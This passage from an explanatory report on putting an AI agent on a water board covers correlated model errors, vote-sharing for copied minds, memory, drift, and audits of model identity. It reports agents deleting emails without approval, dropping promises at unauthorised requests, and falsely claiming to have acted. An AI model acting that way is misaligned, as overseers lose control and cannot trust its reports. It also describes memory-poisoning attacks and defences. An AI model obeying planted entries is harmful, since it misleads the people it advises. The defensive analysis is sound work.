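All these remedies deal with duplicate identity, where one participant appears as several. A body can also have duplicated judgement, where separate participants reach their opinions in the same way. Suppose five of the board's member organisations each send an agent, and each agent has its own principal, key and memory. If all five run on the same model, they may misread a drought report in the same way. The board would then have less independent advice than it thinks, even though nobody has cheated.

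A standard result in statistics shows how much less. Suppose n agents each estimate the August flow, with errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ (the Greek letter rho). A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. If the variance of each agent's error, a measure of its spread, is σ², the variance of their average is

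σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With m independent agents, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five opinions with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent opinions. If each agent's estimate is typically wrong by 10 cubic metres a second, averaging five independent estimates would reduce the error to about 4.5. With the correlation, the error falls only to about 8.2. Adding more agents soon helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 1.7.

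The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates. Yes-or-no votes need different mathematics. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the agents share. If every agent overestimates the flow by 20 cubic metres a second, their average will be too high by the same amount, however many agents there are.

### How often language models err together

Using different companies' models may not solve this, because researchers have found strong links between the errors of different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of test results and 71 on another, measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two related models from Meta, and 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, even though those two have no publicly known connection.

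More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. A board will want the best models available, but replacing weak models with stronger ones may reduce the number of independent opinions it receives, even if each agent's advice improves.

An older paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), compared 37 models on a test of over 12,000 questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers to each question, about 23% of them would have picked the most common one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, and on seven questions at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same answer. In some of these cases, the models may have agreed on a correct answer that the answer key marks as wrong.

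The problem persists in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not reliably pick out the correct answer.

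The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but weak models may also have lowered it, and a board choosing in advance wouldn't know which model would rank first. The 87% can't be used as the correlation in the formula for the effective number because it covers only questions that models got wrong. To estimate the correlation for its own work, the board would have to test the candidate agents on many past forecasting problems and compare their errors.

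The board should also require every member to declare which model their agent uses, and human members to declare any chatbot they consult before meetings. Eight people who ask the same chatbot about the wetlands partly duplicate one another's judgement too. If the board wants an independent check on an AI forecast, a hydrologist's own calculation or a visit to the gauges is likely to add more than a sixth language model.

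How the board should treat agents that share a model depends on the purpose of its seats. If the seats exist to supply expertise, five agents on one model deserve little more weight than one. But if they exist to represent groups such as the towns and the farms, each group has a right to its own vote even if their agents think alike, just as two neighbours each have a vote even if they read the same newspaper. Merging the groups' votes would unfairly reduce their representation because they chose the same software.

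### Voting by minds that can copy themselves

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider AI copies that might deserve a vote in their own right because they have conscious experiences and interests that matter morally. They expect that such minds may become possible in the foreseeable future. These minds could multiply as fast as the hardware allowed. If each had a vote, they could soon form an enormous majority and control taxes, welfare payments and property law.

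Denying the vote to all digital minds would prevent one participant from counting as many, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They suggest testing any rule against the principle that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

Shulman and Bostrom then imagine that humans could make exact duplicates of themselves. Countries would probably change their constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They could, for example, require people who duplicate themselves to share their vote with the copies. If someone made 99 copies, each of the 100 people would have a hundredth of a vote, so copying would add no voting power. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people would accept this rule for human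 duplicates, a similar rule for digital minds may be acceptable too.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) proposes that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. It also suggests that the law could limit the political power of illegally made copies, even if they have the same moral status as anyone else, to remove the incentive to make them. Bostrom and Shulman offer these propositions tentatively and don't fully endorse them.

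The legal scholar Ryan Calo had earlier asked which right we should take away from a sentient machine that claims both the right to copy itself and the right to vote (quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). Vote-sharing would let the machine keep both rights without gaining votes by copying itself.

Copies of an AI don't stay the same. *Strange Intelligence*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), gives the example of Shriya, an AI person who duplicates herself. One Shriya works in a laboratory while the other stays at home with a baby, and over time they become different people. Giving each of them half a vote may seem fair on the first day, but it is harder to defend after twenty years, since the second Shriya never chose to be a copy and has her own life to protect.

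Schwitzgebel also finds problems with other limits. A rich AI person might create a million duplicates just before an election. A seven-year waiting period, typical for immigrants seeking citizenship, would delay the effect by only a few elections. If each AI person were allowed to copy itself once a year, the population could double every year and grow about a thousandfold in ten. He suggests designing AI persons so that reproduction takes them as much time and effort as it takes humans, though the AI persons might find this needlessly restrictive.

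Fractional votes based on doubt about whether an AI system is a person have the same arithmetical problem. If a government thought each system had a 10% chance of being a person and gave it a tenth of a vote, a million systems would still have 100,000 votes. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel adds that such percentages would be impossible to justify precisely and hard to agree on.

Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, so giving any artefact legal personhood would damage both justice and democracy. If she is right, artefacts have no claim to a vote, so there is none to share. But her premise is a strong one, and people who think a machine could be conscious will not accept it.

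*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises the opposite worry with Emma, an imaginary AI system whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Laws and economic rules affect her, but she can't vote, own property or even develop political opinions, because her maker wants a product that offends no customer. On this view, a rule designed to stop vote-buying could wrong somebody like Emma if it left her without a vote. Vote-sharing might do that, since her maker may be a company, which has no vote to share.

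Another objection is to the idea that persons can be counted. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if it were adapting a declaration of human rights to beings that don't fit its categories, such as minds that could merge as well as split. If two voters merged, giving the new mind one vote would penalise them for merging, but giving it two would give a single mind twice the say of others.

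A water board can deal with today's agents without resolving this question. Giving each principal one vote has the same effect as vote-sharing, because forty agents working for the irrigators would share one vote, whether or not any of them has a mind.

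## Keeping memory and commitments across sessions

Counting each principal once stops the AI in the ninth seat from speaking with several voices at one meeting. The board also needs the AI to answer in June for what it said in March, even though a new instance with an empty context has taken over.

Suppose that in March the agent supports a drought rule under which the board will cut releases to irrigators by 20% if the reservoir is below 40% of capacity on 1 June. The board adopts the rule, and farmers choose their crops with it in mind. On 1 June the reservoir is at 36%. The irrigators ask for a waiver, and the agent advises the board to grant it, in a paper that doesn't mention its earlier support for the rule. The board members can't tell whether the agent has reconsidered or has no record of its earlier view.

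Three kinds of continuity could have connected the two meetings. The agent could remember facts, such as the wording of the rule and its reasons for supporting it. It could keep a stable character, and so give the wetlands the same weight as before. Or it could honour its commitments, by treating the rule as binding until the board changes it and explaining any departure from its earlier advice. In people the three usually go together, but they can also occur separately. For example, a tenant may remember signing a lease and still not pay the rent, which they would owe even if they had forgotten signing.

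### Four ways to carry information forward

The contractor can pass information from the March instance to the June one in four main ways, which fail differently.

| Method | What gets lost | Who can edit it | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context: the model rereads the whole file | Details it overlooks in a long text | Whoever assembles the file | The answer conflicts with a page on file |
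| Summary: a shorter text replaces the file | Conditions and side rules | The summarising model, and whoever instructs it | Only by comparison with the original |
| Searchable store: software saves notes and looks them up | Whatever it never saved or fails to find | The agent, the operator and sometimes outsiders | A missing, outdated or false note |
| Fine-tuning: further training changes the weights | Exact wording, dates and sources | Whoever trains the model | Only in the model's answers |

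Rereading everything is the simplest method, but a model can only read a limited amount of text at once, and it becomes less accurate well before that limit. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported losses of 13.9% to 85% as the text grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information.

Many agents therefore summarise their history when it gets too long, a process developers call compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries keep information the agent could reread in its files but drop some rules it couldn't reread. For the ninth seat, losing a gauge reading would do little harm because the database still has it, but an instruction from the chair to publish nothing before the vote might exist only in the conversation and be unrecoverable if the summary omitted it.

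In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. In wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such standing instructions on average. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect these omissions from the summary alone.

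A searchable store avoids some of this by keeping separate notes. If the store is small, the model can read all of it, as an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 does each morning in *Can an LLM dream?* (2026). Each night the agent adds, updates or merges notes and scores their importance from 1 to 5. Merging is risky for a governing body, because "supports the rule if the wetlands stay above their minimum" could be merged with "supports the rule" and lose its condition. In *DyadMem* (2026), models answered well when researchers gave them the right notes, but were less accurate when the system had to save, find and update the notes itself.

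Fine-tuning is the least suitable method for a public seat, because nobody can open the weights and correct one sentence about the drought rule. It also produces a new model version, which would suspend the appointment under the board's rules. It isn't especially reliable either. *RPMem* (2026), which stores a user's history as numerical parameters instead of text, scored 40.22% on one test of memory across sessions, 8.58 percentage points above ordinary fine-tuning.

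### How much current agents remember

The best current models are nearly perfect at simple recall. *MemoryTax* (2026) tested several memory systems on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% when it read the full history, and 97% to 99% when it worked as an agent that could open the conversation file. GPT-6 Luna scored 92% with the full history but only 51% to 82% with keyword search or a dedicated memory product. With Opus 5.5, building the memory for one of those products cost $25.88, more than the $17.84 it cost to answer every question from the full history. A board that meets monthly should probably give the agent its complete minutes rather than rely on search or a memory product.

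However, these tests are easier than the board's problem. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, calculate that 94% of LoCoMo's questions need evidence from no more than two earlier sessions. Their own benchmark, Memora, simulates users over weeks or months, and the average question in its longest version draws on about 28 sessions. More than a third of the changes to what an agent should remember are updates or deletions, so the agent must stop using facts that are no longer true.

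Memora's scoring penalises outdated information:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F)).

P is the share of current facts that the answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of checks that concern outdated facts. Suppose the June paper should contain three current facts and leave out one exemption the board has repealed. If it includes all three facts and the exemption, P is 1, F is 0 and λ is 1/4, so the score is 0.75. The board might judge the paper more harshly, since the repealed exemption could make the whole recommendation wrong.

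Uddin and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six memory systems. The models often reused facts that were no longer valid, and the memory systems helped only slightly. Newer models may do better. The memory systems all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a much older and weaker model, so their results are a poor guide to what the same systems could do today.

### Character drift in long conversations

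An agent with perfect recall could still change how it behaves as an adviser. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) traces concern about this to a 2024 study in which models began to depart from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The study suggested that the original instructions influence a model less as the conversation gets longer.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded this activity while each model played up to 275 roles, and found a direction in it that separates the model's usual assistant character from the others. They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding or writing,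 but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI's own nature.

The user's latest message predicted where a model would be on this scale much better than it predicted how far the model had just moved. A farmer's account of losing his land might therefore affect the agent in the ninth seat more than hours of technical discussion. Lu and colleagues also kept the models' internal activity within its normal range, which cut harmful answers to manipulative role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing measured ability. A contractor that rents a model over the internet usually can't do this because it has no access to the model's internals.

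Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real working sessions, mostly in software development, in *ContextEcho*. They copied a conversation at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded it, so that the test didn't affect the session. A model that would normally deny having preferences might answer "Python" when asked for its favourite programming language. They compared 23 models' answers after one long session with the same models' answers after meaningless text of equal length. Seventeen of the models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session on a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like manner.

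Across all the sessions, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and did not grow, which doesn't fit well with the idea that instructions slowly fade. Compaction did not reset it. A short reminder restored the usual manner, but repeating the instructions worked about as well. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

These figures depend heavily on which AI models graded the answers. Across the full set of sessions, five graders disagreed even on whether the average score had risen or fallen. The test also measures manner more than values, so an agent that says it likes Python may still protect the wetlands. The board would learn more by putting the same few water disputes to its agent before each meeting and comparing the answers. This approach fits Otsuka and colleagues' definition of AI identity as a continuing relationship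 between what an agent is declared to be and what others observe it doing.

### Remembering a promise and being bound by it

Commitments depend less on memory and character, because institutions keep commitments that none of their members remember. A company still has to repay a loan after every manager who agreed to it has left. If all eight human members of the river-basin board retired in April, the drought rule would still apply in June, because it is recorded in the minutes, which their successors must follow.

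In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents keep commitments, which they define as actions an agent owes somebody once a condition holds. Only the person owed the action, somebody that person names or somebody the operator's policy authorises can release the agent. In 1,440 scripted workplace chats, an assistant promised a colleague that it would book a room once the agenda was final, and somebody then tried to cancel the promise.

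The six models made two opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69% of runs after Alice herself cancelled. The stronger gpt-6.1-sol rarely forgot a cancellation, but when another colleague told it to drop the promise, it did so in 83% of runs. So an agent with a good memory could still drop a promise it made to the towns because the irrigators told it to.

Records helped when they contained the right information. gpt-6-luna carried out cancelled promises in 37% of runs when its note accurately said who was owed the promise but didn't mention that Alice had cancelled it. When the note also recorded the cancellation, the rate fell to 3%. Models that kept their own records but had no rule about who could cancel recorded unauthorised cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly with both a record and a one-paragraph rule, and 49% with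 the rule alone. Other models gained less, and Llama-3.1-8B reached only 40%.

The board's secretary can supply both the record and the rule without improving the agent's memory. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that over 90% of standing instructions survived when separate software kept a list of them and attached it to each summary.

Some promises fail simply because the assistant isn't running when they come due. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined replies such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from assistants that run only when a user writes to them. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made such empty promises, or claimed to have done things they hadn't, in 45.9% of replies when given no tools or information about their limits. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also graded the replies. Even with a suitable tool, the models sometimes promised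 a reminder without setting one. The ninth seat's promise of fish counts in April is equally empty unless something starts the agent in April and tells it what it promised, so the secretary's calendar should do both.

A written list doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), agents told interactive stories while keeping explicit lists of facts and required plot points. When players tried to derail the stories, the best model, GPT-5.2, stayed consistent for 20 turns in only 42% of runs. The secretary therefore has to check the agent's papers against the minutes, and the board's rules require the water authority to fulfil any commitment the agent ignores.

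### False entries in memory

Stored notes also allow outsiders to influence meetings they don't attend. Suppose a landowner writes to the board in April and mentions, as if it were common knowledge, that farms with licences from before 1990 are exempt from the drought rule. The agent saves this as a fact. In June the chair asks about the rule, and the software retrieves the note because it matches the question. The June instance sees the note but not the letter, so it has no reason to doubt the claim. Filters that look for hidden commands would miss the letter because it doesn't need to contain any instructions to the agent.

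In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), false entries that made up 1.2% of a memory store reduced accuracy on a standard memory test from 85% to 30%. Attackers don't need direct access to the store. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) cites an attack that used only ordinary questions to the agent and succeeded 76.8% of the time. Developers can't remove the risk just by making memory better. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents that save and retrieve more freely do better on long tasks but are also easier to mislead.

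**Source labels** record where each note came from. They are more useful than judging how convincing a note sounds, since an attacker can write confidently. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* recommends scoring the source and the content separately and using the lower score. If the landowner's letter scores 0.2 as a source and 0.9 for its content, the agent should score the note 0.2. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), planted instructions succeeded about 80% of the time without a source score and never with one, although the models were small and the attack could enter by only one route. However, in one test in *Utility Under Attack*, ranking notes by source pushed every useful note out of the results, and accuracy fell to about 4%. The board has to hear from landowners, so its agent should keep their letters and treat them as claims by interested parties.

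**Signed entries** make the labels harder to change. If the secretary signs each official note, the agent's software can reject any that are forged or altered. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested a related defence, which fixes each note's origin when the software writes it. No attack succeeded, even after eight further sessions, whereas 51% to 61% succeeded against unprotected agents. The paper tested its own design, so independent attackers may still find a way round it.

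**Restricted writing** limits who can add to the official memory. The agent can keep working notes, but only the secretary can turn one into an official entry. This would have kept the landowner's exemption out of the official memory if the secretary had checked it against the minutes. *The Price of Safety* (2026) also describes checks just before a memory affects a decision. The board could require the agent to cite the minutes for every claim about the board's decisions.

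**Review and rollback** deal with false entries that get through. The secretary should keep every old version of the memory and let the towns, farmers and environmental groups inspect the official entries before each meeting. If somebody finds a false entry in July, restoring the March version removes it, but also removes genuine entries made since then. The secretary has to add those back, and must also find every paper that relied on the false entry, because rollback doesn't change those papers.

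### The drought rule in June

Before the agent advises on the waiver, it should receive a short official record containing:

1. the exact wording of the drought rule, whether it is still in force, and who made any changes and when;
2. the agent's full March paper, including its evidence and any conditions it attached;
3. any promises the seat has made, to whom, and who can release it from them;
4. the gauge readings, surveys and forecasts that have arrived since March;
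5. any corrections to the earlier evidence.

The secretary certifies that the first three items match the minutes, and the water authority's hydrologist certifies the measurements. The contractor loads the record but can't edit it. The agent's own notes go in a separate file marked uncertified.

With this record, the agent can be expected to state its March position and explain what has changed and why it matters. For example, it might write that a May survey found the wetlands receiving more groundwater than the March forecast assumed, so they could stay above their minimum flow without the cut. If the survey is sound, the change of mind is justified. If the paper doesn't mention the March position, the secretary should return it, whether the agent lost the information or overlooked it.

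A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any conclusion, so a good explanation isn't proof. An auditor can check by running the agent 20 times on the March evidence and 20 times on the June evidence. The auditor should leave out the March recommendation, since the agent might just repeat it. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for a similar problem, in which stored memories make an assistant too ready to agree with its user.

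| On the March evidence | On the June evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly supports the cut | Mostly supports the waiver | The new evidence changed the advice |
| Mostly supports the waiver | Mostly supports the waiver | The model, instructions or character changed, or the March paper was unusual |
| Divided | Divided | The question is too close for one run to settle |

In the second case, the agent may have found a real mistake in its March reasoning. If so, it should say what the mistake was so that the members can check it. In the third case, the secretary should tell the members how the runs divided, because a single paper would make the advice look firmer than it is.

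Even a justified change of mind doesn't cancel the rule. The agent only advises, and the irrigators can't release the board from a rule that also protects the towns and the wetlands. If the members accept the new evidence, they can vote to grant the waiver. Until they do, the dam's operators apply the 20% cut.

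## Changing the model without losing track of the participant

If the agent supports the waiver even on the March evidence, the auditor has to check whether it still runs on the model that the board approved. The register can't show this, because it lists only what the contractor declared. The contractor or one of its suppliers can change almost everything about the agent while its papers keep the same name and a valid signature.

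### What can change under one name

The most obvious change is new weights, and even a small update can have wide effects. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained the open model Llama-3 8B further on 1,000 examples of computer code, then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the examples, their statistical test distinguished the updated model from the original in more than half of trials, although the passages had nothing to do with code. An update meant to improve programming could also alter the ninth seat's advice on wetlands.

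A compressed model keeps its name even though its weights have changed. The supplier stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Only two of the nine companies behind these services had disclosed any technique that could change the answers.

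Without changing the weights, the contractor can also edit the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, or replace the agent's tools. If the contractor replaced the connection to the river gauges with a public weather site, the same model could reach different conclusions. Otsuka and colleagues place most weaknesses in agents' identity at the level of prompts and tools, where an attacker can inject instructions or misuse tools without changing the model.

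In a silent substitution, the supplier runs a different model from the one it sells. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of the 24 services they tested, 11 failed an identity check. Two services sold as GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Official suppliers may behave much better, but a contractor trying to save money could buy from a reseller without telling the board.

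A model's behaviour can also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the software from choosing the most likely next word, so some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

Asking the agent which model it runs on doesn't help. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, told three other companies' models in a system prompt that they were Meta's Llama, and this made their answers about their identity much less accurate. Models answered direct questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time.

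### When the supplier retires the model

Anthropic retired its model Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, about six months after announcing the date. If the ninth seat had depended on that model, its term would have ended on a date that neither the board nor the water authority had chosen. Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which gives a board that meets monthly about two meetings to find a replacement.

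Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It has also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expresses, but it hasn't committed to acting on them. But the board can question a preserved model only while it is running. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request, but hasn't promised to do the same for every model.

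A contractor that uses an open model can keep its own copy of the weights and run it for as long as it has suitable hardware. The board can then decide when to change models, though it may not have the developer's help if somebody finds a fault. If the contractor rents a model, the board should ask for a contract that fixes the version, sets a longer notice period and requires the contractor to propose a successor before the old model becomes unavailable.

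### Comparing two sets of answers

Model equality testing, the method that Gao and colleagues developed, needs only the text that a service returns. It compares the fragments that make up each answer, known as tokens. An auditor could apply it to the ninth seat's model like this:

1. Choose 25 prompts and fix the settings, such as the temperature.
2. Collect ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the approved model, and ten from the service the contractor uses now.
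3. Compare the answers to each prompt in pairs, position by position, and note how often both have the same token.
4. Average the results within each set and between the two sets. If pairs within each set agree in 30% of positions, but pairs across the sets agree in only 24%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12.
5. Shuffle the answers to each prompt into two new sets and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
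6. Conclude that the service differs if the real distance is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

The test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real change, of 77.4% across a range of altered models. It detected every swap between different models except within the Llama family, where it distinguished the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 in 75% of trials. Cai and colleagues found it much weaker at detecting compression of smaller models, with a power below 20%.

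Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of error on six services they had set up themselves, so they knew which model each one ran. Model equality testing wrongly flagged an honest service 4.67% of the time and missed a substitution 18.67% of the time. These rates matter when somebody repeats the test. Over 12 monthly tests of an honest service, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0467)¹² ≈ 44%.

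The auditor should therefore repeat the test after an alarm. If the errors are independent, two false alarms in a row would occur about 0.2% of the time. Requiring both tests to raise an alarm would also reduce the chance of detecting a real substitution to about 66%, but a substitution that continues would be tested again the next month.

The method also needs a trusted set of answers for comparison, which may be impossible to collect once the supplier has changed or retired the model. So the secretary should store several hundred answers on the day the board approves a model.

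### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a short profile of a model's behaviour that an auditor can store and compare. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, obtained one from a model's answers to five trivial questions, each a choice from a list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and these preferences differ from model to model.

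The auditor first asks the approved model each question 1,000 times and counts the answers. Later, the auditor asks the current service each question 50 times. Suppose the approved model picked the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, but the service picks it in only 18 of 50. A standard chi-squared test, which compares the two sets of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.0008, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed.

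The other four questions may show nothing unusual, and simply averaging their p-values with this one would hide the evidence. Miao and colleagues use a formula that lets one strong result stand out:

T = average of tan[π(½ − p)] over the five questions

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

The tangent turns a very small p into a very large number and a p of 0.5 into zero. With one p of 0.0008 and four of 0.5, the combined p is about 0.004, so the auditor would reject the claim that the service behaves like the approved model.

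Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they examined most closely, an audit with 250 requests was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents. The reference fingerprint costs up to 96 cents, but the auditor can reuse it.

The high accuracy depends on everything else staying the same. When the researchers kept the model but made minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, the test flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. When they asked for a particular style or format, it flagged DeepSeek's Flash model in at least 99% of audits. Yet for both models, it never flagged some much larger changes. An alarm on the ninth seat could therefore mean a new model, a new prompt or a new setting, and the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the prompt is unchanged. The contractor should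 let the auditor take one fingerprint of the complete agent and another of the model without its instructions, to help narrow down the cause.

A service can pass an identity check and still give much less accurate answers than the official model. All three resellers in Zhang and colleagues' audit passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google. The researchers could not establish the cause. A board that checked only the fingerprint would have missed the drop in accuracy.

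A dishonest supplier can also use the approved model for only some requests. Miao and colleagues simulated cases where half the requests went to a substitute. Their estimates of that share were typically off by about six percentage points with 50 answers per question, and three points with 200. A supplier that recognised the test questions could send all of them to the approved model and everything else to a cheaper one. Fifty requests to pick a colour would be easy to distinguish from a water board's normal work, so the auditor should also ask realistic questions about the river at irregular times.

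Developers can instead embed a fingerprint by training a model to give an unusual reply to a secret phrase. The auditor sends the phrase and checks the reply. The developer has to add the fingerprint before the audit, and if it survives further training, an altered copy will give the same reply as the approved version.

### Attestation from the hardware

Statistical tests use a model's answers to infer which model is running. Attestation gives more direct evidence, because the processor signs a statement of what it has loaded. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the running model matches it.

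Some processors can run software in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which is designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading or altering what is inside. The ninth seat could use one as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the contractor starts the agent, the protected system calculates a hash of the software, the weights and the standing instructions. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original.
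3. The secretary's computer sends a single-use random number, so that the contractor can't reuse an old statement.
4. The chip signs the hashes, the random number and a new public key that the protected software has just created.
5. The secretary's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms the random number and compares the hashes with those in the register.
6. The protected software signs the agent's paper with its new key, so the secretary can tell that the paper came from the software that the chip described.

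Without the last step, the contractor could show the secretary one properly attested machine and use another to write the papers. A developer can keep its weights secret and still allow this check by publishing only their hash.

A hash match involves no sampling, so it avoids the error rates of the statistical tests. But it covers only what the system included in the hash, so an attested agent can still read altered gauge data from outside. Even a harmless software repair produces a new hash, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. An attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to extract its keys. Cai and colleagues see such hardware as a possible way to prove a model's integrity, but providers would have to agree to install and use it.

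The board also needs to ask what an attestation covers. Otsuka and colleagues warn that the usual certificates for running programs authenticate the container, the package in which a program runs, but don't guarantee what the program will do. A hash stored in an identity record only as a label proves even less. Ramil and colleagues show that an attacker who controls the issuer can have it certify a replacement model, so they compare the agent's behaviour with its declared model while the agent runs. Their design avoids special hardware so that it works on more machines, but this brings back the uncertainty of behavioural tests.

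### Checking one answer when answers vary

Attestation and fingerprints cover the service as a whole. If somebody disputes the March paper itself, the same model can be run again on the same input, but the texts can differ even if nobody has tampered with anything, partly because of the batching described earlier. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batch size alone changed between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens in two Llama models. At a rate of 0.4%, a 300-token answer has about a 70% chance of differing somewhere. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) traces similar differences to the software that runs the model, by finding the first token at which the outputs of two programs differ.

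Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by having the supplier and the checker share a seed, a starting number that fixes every random choice in advance. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A checker with the same weights and seed should therefore pick almost all the same tokens, and in the experiments more than 98% matched.

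For each mismatch, the checker calculates how far the supplier's token fell short. If the checker's choice has a total of 8.214, rounding probably explains a supplier's total of 8.211, but probably not one of 5.1. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for machines known to be honest. It can process the finished text all at once, so checking is usually faster than writing.

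Within 300 tokens, this method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the unaltered model almost perfectly. Milder compression of the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The smallest changes were hard to detect when the checker had to allow for different chips, and when the test model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the larger ones. The board should therefore require the auditor to use the same kind of chip and software as the contractor.

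A second version of the method compares compressed records of the model's internal activity and can detect 4-bit compression of the model from two tokens. However, it cannot prove that the model wrote the text, which matters for a public seat. The contractor could write a paper by hand, feed it through the approved model and obtain valid records. The version with a shared seed would expose this, because it checks whether the model would have chosen those words itself.

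The checker needs the weights, so for a closed model only the developer, or an auditor it trusts, can do the full check. Mathematical proofs could remove the need for that trust, but they are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a small Llama model. At that speed, the proof for a 2,000-token paper would take about two months and arrive long after the board's vote.

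### An acceptance test for a new model

When the contractor openly proposes a successor, the board needs to know how the change affects decisions. These checks can show that a model has changed, which the board already knows from the proposal.

Suppose the agent has advised for or against several hundred licence applications. The contractor draws two separate random samples of 200 past cases each. The old model repeats its earlier advice in 194 cases (97%) from the first sample. The new model matches the old model's earlier advice in 182 cases (91%) from the second. The old model's six reversals show how much disagreement occurs without any change of model.

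The gap is 6 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, the auditor first pools the samples, which gives a matching rate of (194 + 182) / 400 = 0.94. The standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, is

√(0.94 × 0.06 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.024.

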